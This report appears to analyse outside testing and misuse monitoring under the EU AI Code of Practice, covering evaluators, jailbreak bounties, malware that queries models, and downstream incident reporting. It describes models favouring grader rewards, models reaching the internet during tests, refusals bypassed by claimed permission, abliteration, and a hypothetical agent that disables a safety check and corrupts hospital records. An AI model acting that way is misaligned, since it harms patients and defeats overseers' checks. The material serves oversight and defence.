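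The Code also lets a signatory disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, which could become a loophole. If model B is slightly more capable than model A and has its own completed assessment, the company could use B as the reference for model C, which is slightly more capable again. The appendix doesn't expressly require the company to compare C with A. After several such steps, the latest model could be much more capable than the last one that outsiders tested, although the company would have to ignore a fairly obvious trend.

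If a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full duties for the models that relied on it. Evaluators could lack access to those models for much of that time.

### Selection, retaliation and publication

Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria they use to assess applications. These published criteria are the easiest part of the duty for an outsider to check. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures can differ depending on whether evaluators get access to the released version, its chain of thought or the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. For example, a company might reasonably let 20 groups test the released version but only three test the helpful-only model.

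Signatories may not train their models on an evaluator's tests without express permission. They also may not take "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, for example by suing an evaluator or blocking its accounts. The evaluator keeps this protection as long as it meets five conditions:

1. It does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed this.
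2. It does not intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law. If it comes across such data, it collects only what it needs, does not pass the data on, and deletes them as soon as the law allows.
3. It does not intentionally use its access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
4. It does not use its findings to threaten anyone. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
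5. It follows the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The fifth condition also limits the signatory, which must state in its procedure that it can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible only if "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. But this exception best fits the most serious findings. A developer can usually repair a model on its own servers within a few months, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so it might argue that a flaw in those should stay secret for much longer.

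### What signatories provide so far

Most public evidence on outside testing concerns models that have not yet been released. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only on testing before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to supplement their own, but signatories of the Code have since agreed to more than that.

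OpenAI described its arrangements with independent evaluators in November 2025. Groups testing for cyber and biological risks used versions of its models with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read the models' chain of thought. Measure 3.5 requires this kind of access, but OpenAI gave it before release, and gives it only where OpenAI thinks it is necessary for the test.

The contracts are further from the Code. OpenAI published excerpts that require assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work, with no deadline for its answer. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions. An assessor with these terms could probably publish what it found in ChatGPT without approval, but would need approval for results from the helpful-only version. OpenAI wrote the terms for testing before release, and would have to change them for access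 under Measure 3.5, because an open-ended right of approval conflicts with the 30-day limit.

OpenAI has since set out new principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them and whether its own teams kept to the conditions on which they had judged a model safe.

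Much of the recent debate is about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, full editorial control, and funding that would not disappear after an unflattering report.

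OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations in a pilot that the company began in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

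OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Even full employee-level access would not by itself satisfy Measure 3.5. Apollo's team will look at training, testing and use inside OpenAI, whereas the Measure covers the versions on the market. Apollo has good reason to look there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. But millions of people may still be using last year's model,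 and a company could have six evaluators in its offices without giving any of them access to that model's helpful-only version.

### How the AI Office wants to judge evaluators

At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published its workshop report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to test for it, and be independent of the developer. The experts generally liked the proposal but asked for clarifications. They also suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

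The report gives the Office's current views, which may change, so it is not a binding standard. The scores would also not apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, because it excluded them from the workshop. Still, a signatory that chose an evaluator with an obviously low score could expect to be asked why. The Commission also describes external evaluators as a "key element" of assessing systemic risks under Article 55, which suggests it expects developers outside the Code to use them too.

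Financial independence is hard to score because developers often pay for the tests. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. The Code's glossary rules out financial "dependence" but not all payment. A developer's contract would probably be acceptable if it were one of an evaluator's 20, but an evaluator that got half its income from one developer could hardly afford to lose that income.

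The people who judge developers' independence rules have not fully settled the rules for their own independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, has an employment check that misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps look fairly easy to close with disclosure rules and waiting periods, and OpenAI's pilot has some of both.

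His point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants to test the next model, even if nobody at the company has threatened it. The Code bans legal and technical retaliation, but a company that turns down the evaluator's next application has arguably done neither. The published selection criteria offer some protection, since the company would need a reason that fits them. A stronger safeguard would be to have someone outside the company choose some of the evaluators.

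### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is an open or invitation-only offer to pay people who find flaws. The company first defines which products people may attack, which methods they may use and what counts as a flaw. It then sets the rewards, which are usually higher for more serious flaws. Staff triage the reports by checking whether they can reproduce the flaw, whether someone has already reported it and how serious it is. Finally, the company fixes what it can, pays the finder and agrees with them on what either side may publish.

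The same term covers two quite different programmes, and the Code treats them differently.

| | Harmful model behaviour | Software security |
|---|---|---|
| Typical finding | A way to make the model answer dangerous questions | A flaw that exposes other users' chats |
| Evidence | Repeated success, because the same prompt may fail next time | Usually one working demonstration |
| Repair | New filters or more training, which may not close the gap completely | Usually a software update |
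| Place in the Code | Measure 3.5, as an example to consider | Appendix 4.5, as a listed security safeguard "as appropriate" |
| If the signatory leaves it out | It needs other monitoring that is good enough overall | It needs another safeguard that achieves the same objective |

Measure 3.5 doesn't specify which kind of bounty. But it covers a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and a bounty for reporting stolen passwords would reveal little about those.

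In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer call bug bounties "no longer optional" for advanced AI. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes commercially. Their claim is too strong for model behaviour and only somewhat more accurate for software security.

### What bounty hunters have found

Anthropic has published the most about its bug bounty programmes for model behaviour. In one described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a system built to block questions about dangerous weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that worked on all ten target questions. Nobody found one, but the system was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

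In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for anyone to attack. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of testing. Specialist testers would charge far more, though nearly all the participants earned nothing.

The second result shows why a company should be careful about claiming that nobody broke its system, though it doesn't prove that more attackers made the difference, because they were attacking a different version. A bounty without a winner could mean that the safeguards are strong, that the reward was too low or that the right people never applied, as with the newer Anthropic classifier that experts outside the bounty programme broke.

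OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. It vetted the applicants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy makes sense for such findings, but because of it, other developers may not learn of a method that works on their models too.

Bounty participants mostly find the kinds of problems that earn a prize. If the prize is for getting the model to answer questions about weapons, few participants will check whether it manipulates lonely users. Loss of control is also hard to cover with a bounty, because it is hard to define a winning entry for a model that misbehaves when nobody has asked it to.

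### Leaderboards and research partnerships

Measure 3.5 also lists community evaluations and public leaderboards. One leaderboard, the Systemic Risk Index, covers the Code's four main risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded the items and also placed them in longer simulated tasks, because a model may have seen the originals during training.

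Overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted only the lowest score on each item. This suggests that a model with a good average may still fail if someone rephrases the question a few times.

The leaderboard also lets readers decide how much a model's ability should count against it. It combines a safety score s with an ability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is the weight that the reader gives to ability. A model with a safety score of 80 and an ability score of 60 gets 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5 and 40 if w is 1. Readers who choose different weights could therefore rank the same models differently from the same test results.

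In a survey of 21 users, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only ten felt they understood what it did not represent. A signatory could use a leaderboard like this to notice that its model has fallen behind others on some risk. But the leaderboard would be poor evidence that a risk is acceptable, because public benchmarks cover some harms thinly or not at all.

Research partnerships can study models in more depth. Before its pilot, Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on how models change during training. Their joint work showed that models can increasingly favour what they predict a grader will reward over what the user asked for. A leaderboard would probably miss this because it tests only finished models. An organisation that has spent years publishing with a developer may know its models better than any other outsider, but could find it harder to pass a strict test of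 independence.

### Reporting one flaw to several developers

A method that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. If the finder tells only one company, the others remain exposed and may not hear of the method until the finder publishes it. Longpre and colleagues proposed coordinated reporting of AI flaws in 2025.

Coordination could start with a common form that records the affected models, the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often those steps work and how serious the result is. A trusted intermediary could then send the report to every developer whose model might be affected. The finder would not have to fill in a separate form for each developer under different rules, and the developers could agree on a publication date.

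The Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication runs separately for each signatory, starting when it learns of the findings. If an evaluator tells one company in March and another in May, the second can delay publication into June. An evaluator who publishes earlier may lose protection from retaliation by the second company. Telling every company on the same day avoids this, but the limit does not bind developers that have not signed the Code.

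Legal protection is also incomplete. The Code's ban on retaliation covers independent external evaluators, but bounty hunters have to rely on the terms of their programme, and someone who finds a flaw by chance, without being invited to test the model, may have no promise of protection from the company. A developer that wanted such reports could extend the same five conditions to anyone who tests its models in good faith.

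A shared system would also concentrate a lot of dangerous information in one place, so an intermediary would need good security and should send full details only to companies that need them. A developer could often use a general description first to check whether it is affected.

### Objections about security and cost

Industry opposed the access rules while the experts were still drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper, argued that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, time, computing power and engineering support went far beyond existing practice. It said developers gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

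The security worry is reasonable because a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal who stole an evaluator's password. Tests can also go wrong when no criminal is involved. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests run by two outside partners, beyond the testers' intended boundaries. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which Measure 3.5 requires signatories to offer.

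These incidents are a good reason to run the riskiest tests in a well-secured environment, but not to stop those tests. The Code already lets a signatory keep the model on its own premises and set stricter security for the helpful-only version. Evaluators then don't need a copy of the weights. However, a company can more easily watch evaluators on its own premises, so the limits on what it may do with their results matter more.

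Bug bounties can't replace access to the model without its safeguards. Bounty hunters normally attack the released model, so they can show that its safeguards fail but not what the model could do without them. If nobody wins the bounty, the company still doesn't know how much harm its safeguards are preventing.

The cost objection is weaker. Computing power for long tests of AI agents is expensive, and staff have to answer evaluators' questions, but for a large developer this is probably a small expense next to training the model. A small developer may find the expense much harder to bear, even with the AI Office's help. Because similarly safe models are exempt, no signatory has to repeat the evaluation for each minor release, at least.

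### From a successful attack to a rate of misuse

Testers can show what people can make a released model do and roughly how hard it is, but not how often anyone does it. Suppose an evaluator finds a method that gets past the safeguards in 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries it three times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator would get the same 30% result whether ten people a month used the method this way, with six or seven succeeding, or 10,000 did, with more than 6,500 succeeding.

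The developer needs its usage data to tell these cases apart. Once it knows the method, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses and use a classifier to count new ones. The search may miss attackers who changed the wording. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer would have to look for public signs of the method.

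## Forums, social media, malware and incident databases

Attackers discuss AI models on forums, sell tools built on these models and leave code on the computers they break into. Investigators can study these traces without seeing anyone's logs. This work, known as open-source intelligence, matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use downloaded copies.

The Code lists most of these sources only as examples, although signatories must review some outside sources for signs of serious incidents.

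### How Google found PROMPTFLUX

An analyst has to choose where to look, collect material, filter it, confirm that a particular model was involved and judge how serious the case is. Google went through all these steps in June 2025, when it found malware it named PROMPTFLUX.

1. **Place.** Google's analysts searched VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files to have many antivirus programs check them. Malware authors use it too. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that the author of PROMPTFLUX kept uploading new versions, probably to test whether antivirus programs would catch them.
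2. **Collection.** The analysts looked for uploaded code that contacted Gemini, Google's own model.
3. **Filtering.** Most programs that contact Gemini are harmless, so a search like this is useful only if analysts can pick out the few that also behave like malware.
4. **Confirmation.** The code contained a key for Gemini's programming interface and named the version it wanted. It asked Gemini to rewrite the malware so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it.
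5. **Severity.** The author had disabled the rewriting function, and the malware could not yet break into a device or network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) therefore classed it as experimental.

Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and used the case to improve its classifiers and Gemini. Confirmation was unusually easy in this case because the malware named the model and the company searching for the malware had developed that model.

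### Public forums and social media

Public forums are most useful for finding ways around a model's safeguards, because people post the prompts that worked for them. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 such prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked very reliably on the versions of ChatGPT available at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

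A developer can easily check a posted prompt by running it on its own model, but it can't do the same with a user's claim that the model helped him make a poison. Such a claim is weak evidence about the model, though it may still be worth passing to the police.

On social media, analysts mostly look for what a model has produced, such as fake articles or comments, which are hard to connect with the prompts behind them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propaganda groups asked AI for help with articles and other material, but that Google had not found the results in public. The groups may never have published them, or may have rewritten them first. Google also found videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that appeared to imitate the voices of real journalists, but it did not name the tool used to make them.

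### Criminal marketplaces

*Malla* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, was the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models. They examined 212 services, identified eight models behind them and recovered 182 prompts for getting past safeguards. Some sellers used uncensored models, while others resold access to commercial models with a jailbreak added.

Google now tracks advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. In 2025, sellers advertised almost every notable tool as able to help with phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information). They priced the tools like ordinary software, offering free versions with advertising and subscriptions that added image generation or programming access.

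An advertisement shows what a seller thinks people will buy, but not whether the product works or what it is built on. Some sellers exaggerate, and others take the money and deliver nothing. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from the research arm of a security company, notes that supposedly malicious chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT often rely on ChatGPT with extra instructions.

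A developer that suspects a service of secretly using its model could send an unusual phrase through the service and then search its own logs for that phrase. A match would identify the account the service uses. This works only if the model runs on the developer's own servers and the developer keeps the text for long enough. The developer may also have to pay a criminal for access to the service, so it should ask its lawyers first.

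Counting advertisements is a poor way to track how much criminals use AI. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. But experienced members also taught newcomers to build their own replacements for WormGPT and shared the scripts, so the number of advertisements could fall while use rises.

Much of the trade also takes place in private chat groups and invitation-only forums. Security firms maintain false identities there, sometimes for years. Most AI developers would do better to buy these firms' reports than to try to infiltrate the groups themselves.

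### Software and model repositories

A signatory can search Hugging Face and code-sharing sites such as GitHub for attack tools that use its model and for altered copies of the model.

Google found attackers experimenting with a GitHub project that gives Claude Code a knowledge base of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The project is equally useful to people who fix flaws, so someone who finds it online learns little about misuse. Google's evidence came from watching what particular attackers did with it.

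Altered copies are a bigger concern for open-weight models. People can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, merging it with another model, or using "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern that makes it refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* confirmed 173 uncensored models derived from 98 open-source ones, and identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models. The applications' services ranged from erotic role-play to malicious code.

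The same study reports that 25 uncensored models had more than a million downloads each, and that one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million. Download counts indicate how widely a model has spread but not how many people misuse it. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose base model that its developer released without safeguards, and many people downloaded it for ordinary research. It is also far too small to count as a systemic-risk model.

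Even a small team can check an entire model-hosting platform. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files. They later changed the models' chat templates, which format each prompt, so that the models printed the command for unpacking the hidden program. A single check when the files first appeared might have missed this second step, so repositories need repeated scans. The "victims" in the article's title are downloads, and someone can download a file without running it.

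Scanning the files of a model copy can reveal a hidden program, but not whether the model has lost its safeguards. To check that, the developer has to run the copy on dangerous questions, which takes much more computing power. The developer could start with the most downloaded copies and any advertised as uncensored.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware now contacts a language model while running and acts on the answers. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Gemini and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that VOLTA steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to rank its victims' most valuable assets. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a system for controlling infected computers that has built-in AI and that the security group Cisco Talos found in actual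 use.

Malware that uses a model to write code is hard to recognise by its code, which may be different each time. But the malware needs a prompt and a way to reach the model, and both usually leave traces in the file. SentinelLABS therefore searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for the distinctive patterns in model providers' access keys. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and many probably came from programmers who had left their keys in ordinary software by mistake.

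Searching for prompts worked better. SentinelLABS extracted prompts from files, used a language model to score how malicious they were, and then read the highest-scoring ones. Across both searches, it found several previously unknown attack tools. One, MalTerminal, used GPT-4 to write ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI service address that the company retired in November 2023, so it is probably the oldest known malware of this kind. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

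Cisco Talos has since released a free toolkit for such searches, which Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, explains. It uses up to 24 filters and needs only information about a file, such as the text inside it and its behaviour in a test environment, so analysts don't have to download the malware. It sorts the results into three tiers:

- The file contains traces of AI, such as the address of a model service.
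- The combination of traces suggests that the file uses AI for an attack.
- The file matches a known family of AI malware.

Little of what these searches find has reached a victim. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) analysed 405 samples for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The collection was broad enough to include installers that only borrowed the name of a popular AI app, as SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* points out. Unit 42 compared the samples with records from its customers' computers and networks. Only 12 had appeared on a protected computer, and about 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in test environments.

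That is good evidence against treating every new sample as an attack. But the records cover only one company's customers, and the 405 could not include malware that nobody had linked to AI. Attackers can also use AI without putting it in their malware. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examined this kind of use through logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' own computers. Some attackers had used the tools to write sophisticated malicious code, and others to expand criminal campaigns or look for software flaws. They often got past a refusal just by claiming to have permission.

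Biasini concludes that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", while McBroom finds little AI malware in real attacks. Both can be right, because a program that an attacker wrote with Claude Code does not need to connect to Claude when it runs. A signatory that searched only for malware calling its model would miss this use. Biasini's logs are also a biased sample, since they come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind.

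Analysts also have to check whether the AI part of a piece of malware works. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises a Unit 42 analysis of a password stealer whose connection to GPT-3.5 Turbo did nothing useful. The analysts called it "AI theater".

A security firm's discovery can also start a reporting deadline. Under the Code's text as published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of their model's involvement. If a security firm publishes an article about malware that names a signatory's model and has caused such a breach, the signatory should count the five days from when its staff read the article.

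### Working out which model was involved

The table lists common traces, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Trace | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log on an attacker's computer | The tool, the requests and often the answers | Careful attackers delete it |
| Access key inside malware | The service and, for the company running it, the account | The key may be stolen |
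| Model name or service address in the code | The model the author meant to use | The connection may not work or may be a disguise |
| Watermark | That a certain developer's model made the content | Editing can remove it, and users of open-weight models may be able to turn it off |
| Style of the code or text | That some model probably helped | Many models write alike |
| Claim by a seller or forum user | What the person wants others to believe | The person may be lying or mistaken |

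An access key found in malware is especially useful to the company that issued it, because the company can look up the account and see what else it was used for. But PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, carried 284 different Hugging Face keys that had appeared in a 2023 collection of leaked passwords and keys, so the accounts would have led investigators to the victims of an earlier theft. The operators of PROMPTSPY can replace its Gemini keys after infecting a phone, so the key in a sample may not be the one in use.

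Malware that appears to contact an AI model may not be using one. Akamai examined malware that contacted an address with the same ending as those used for chat models. The requests lacked the headers that a real model service requires, so the attacker was probably using the address to disguise ordinary instructions to the malware.

When AI has helped to write a program but does not run inside it, the code's style is often the only evidence of AI use. In May 2026, Google reported an attack program that exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It did not believe that the model was Gemini but could not name another. The security company Huntress drew a similar conclusion about a script from a break-in on 3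 June 2026, titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the clues included a placeholder server name, too many backup methods and excessive use of colour.

Such findings help with Measure 3.1, which covers information about AI in general, but are of little use for Measure 3.5, because a signatory cannot tell whether a finding concerns its own model. A signatory could ask its model to write a similar program and compare the two, but a close match would show only that the model could have written the original.

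A single piece of malware may also use several models. CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses its next action, and it can continue if one is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). A researcher with the malware file can see that it uses all four, which no single company's logs would show.

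### Press reports, police reports and incident databases

Police can seize a phone or laptop and read the chats on it, so they can sometimes identify with confidence which model a suspect used. In January 2025, for example, police in Las Vegas announced that the man who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel there had asked ChatGPT about explosives. But police usually publish such details late or not at all, and they may not think to look for AI use.

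Journalists cover more cases but usually know less about the model. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) analysed about 200 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Fakes of real people were the most common kind of misuse, and most cases required little technical skill. These findings partly reflect what journalists can see, because a fake video of a politician is meant to be public, while a well-written phishing email reaches only its victims.

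The two best-known collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the press:

- **The AI Incident Database**, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors check it and either create a new numbered incident or add it to an existing one. The database had passed 1,200 incidents by late 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new ones for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.
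- **The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** uses software to scan news from around the world, pick out articles about harm from AI and group those about the same event. It lists thousands of events. It also includes "hazards", which could have led to harm but did not, much like the Code's near misses.

Human editors can spot misleading articles more easily than software, but software can process far more articles. Both miss events that no one has written about. A celebrity deepfake may lead to dozens of articles, while a small company that loses money to an AI-written scam may tell nobody. Articles often attribute an incident to "AI" or "a chatbot" without naming the model, so a signatory that searches only for its own product will miss cases.

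The press can exaggerate AI-enabled attacks as well as overlook them. Unit 42 found that they appear more prominent in media coverage than they are in practice. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project, so a count based on the first headlines would have included an attack that never happened.

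As with drug-safety reports, a signatory should use these databases to find cases to investigate, not to estimate how often its model causes harm.

### What analysts may collect

Social media companies have made large-scale monitoring harder. In 2023, X ended free access to its API, and in 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts. Many platforms also forbid automated data collection in their terms of use.

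The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give certain researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks to the EU. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, so an AI developer's safety team would not qualify. A university group might qualify, and the developer could then use any findings it published.

Public posts are still personal data under the GDPR, but the law restricts their use somewhat less than that of private chats. The ban on using sensitive data has an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, which could cover a forum user's own political opinions. A developer often needs only the jailbreak prompt and the date, and can leave out the poster's name.

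Monitoring closed forums carries different legal risks. Depending on the country, an analyst may commit a crime by logging in with someone else's account or by buying stolen passwords to gain a seller's trust. This is another reason to leave such work to specialists.

### Open-weight models

The PROMPTSTEAL malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model, to write commands for collecting documents and system information from the infected computer. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

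The malware's requests to Alibaba's model went through Hugging Face's service, so Alibaba would not have had them in its own logs. Ukraine's cyber emergency team reported the malware in July 2025, and analysts could read the model's name in the code, so Alibaba could have learned of the case from their reports. The model's contribution was probably modest, because a competent attacker could have written the same commands by hand.

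If attackers run a model on their own machines, no company has a record of the prompts. Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team told Axios that he worried about hackers downloading open models and turning down the safeguards. Biasini describes a similar case, in which an attacker switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version that completed it. A developer that saw only the refusal in its logs might have counted it as a success.

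Cisco Talos's toolkit has a filter for such cases that looks for the names of programs and file types used to run models locally. The filter can show that a file may run a model on the victim's computer, but analysts need the model file or its name to identify the model, and the attacker can change the name.

This filter will probably work better for small models than for systemic-risk ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, exceeded the 10^25 threshold in training and takes up about 800 gigabytes in its original format. Malware can't secretly install that on an office laptop. An attacker would run the model on a rented server and have the malware contact the server. The model can't be identified from the server's address.

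The developer of a large open-weight model therefore can't rely on malware collections alone. It also needs to track altered copies of the model on repositories, test the popular ones, and read the forums where people explain how to run them. Even then, it may learn about a serious attack only if investigators seize the server or find the attacker's prompt log.

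## Reports from companies that build on the model

When a model runs inside another company's product, that company often has the best evidence of a failure. Security researchers and journalists rarely see inside a hospital's database, for example, and the developer's logs may contain only the commands the model sent to the database. Under the Code, signatories should help such companies report problems, but it doesn't bind those companies because they haven't signed it.

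### Who sees what

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into four groups: those that develop a model, those that train it further for a special purpose, those that build it into a product, and those that use the product in their work. One company can belong to several groups. Many customers get access through a cloud reseller.

The table shows what each party would typically know if a software firm built an agent on a model and sold it to a hospital.

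| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and answers, if its contracts let it keep them | The hospital, its database and the damage |
| Cloud reseller | The software firm's account and how much it uses the model | What the agent's actions led to |
| Software firm | The agent's instructions, tools and actions | Whether other firms have had the same failure |
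| Hospital | Missing records and the effect on patients | Which model the agent runs on |
| Patient | Their own treatment | That an AI agent was involved |

Under the AI Act, most information flows from the developer towards the user. The developer must give companies that build on its model documentation about what the model can do and where it fails. A company that makes a high-risk system must then give its own customers instructions for use.

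Teichmann calls logging a "two-way interface" because logs can also show developers how their models perform in practice. The AI Act requires professional users of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to send the logs to the model's developer. Developers therefore get this feedback only if someone chooses to provide it.

### An agent damages a hospital's records

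Suppose the software firm's agent removes duplicate patient files by merging them. One Friday night, a check on dates of birth keeps rejecting its proposed merges. The agent switches the check off and merges 300 pairs of files that belong to different people. On Monday, a nurse notices that a patient's penicillin allergy is missing from their file.

The news would probably travel like this:

1. The hospital rings the software firm's support line and reports missing records.
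2. The firm reads the agent's log and finds that the agent switched off the check. It takes away the agent's permission to do that, helps the hospital restore what it can, and closes the case.
3. The cloud reseller hears nothing, because its service worked normally all weekend.
4. The developer hears nothing either. At most, it has a long series of database commands that look like ordinary office work.

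The software firm has fixed a fault in its product. It matters more to the developer that its model disabled a safeguard to finish a task, because this bears on the risk of loss of control. An accounting firm's agent might have done the same thing a week earlier. Only the developer could connect the two cases, because neither firm would know about the other.

It is also unclear whether this is a serious incident. A hospital can be critical infrastructure, but the disruption must be serious and irreversible to qualify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), losing patient data that nobody can reliably restore counts as irreversible. If Thursday's backup works and no patient has come to harm, the case is closer to a near miss. If a patient has already received penicillin and needed emergency treatment, that may count as serious harm to health even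 if the backup works.

The draft covers high-risk AI systems and leaves incidents involving systemic-risk models to the Code and other guidance. A signatory could still reasonably follow the draft's interpretation, since both regimes define a serious incident the same way.

If the hospital permanently loses the 300 patients' records, the signatory has two days to tell the AI Office. But the two days start only when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. In this example it never does, so it wouldn't miss the deadline even if it never reported the loss.

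The Hugging Face hack was the best-known incident of 2026, and the AI Office heard about it directly from OpenAI, as Herbosch (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI had run the internal test that led to the hack, so it didn't need a customer to explain what its models had been doing.

### What the Code expects of signatories

The Code's recital on cooperation covers licensees and companies that modify or build on a model. It mentions agreements to share information, with proportionate protection for sensitive material, but doesn't require signatories to make them.

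The developer's firm duty, in Measure 9.1, is to tell others about direct reporting channels, "if available". This clearly covers the hospital, but the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. In practice, the developer has to ask the software company to pass on the address of the developer's channel or the AI Office's.

Other Measures depend on signatories knowing a fair amount about how companies use their models. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must explain in the Model Report their assumptions about how others will build the model into AI systems, and the uncertainties in those assumptions. A material change in how the model is integrated can be a reason to update the report. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of these integrations, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them.

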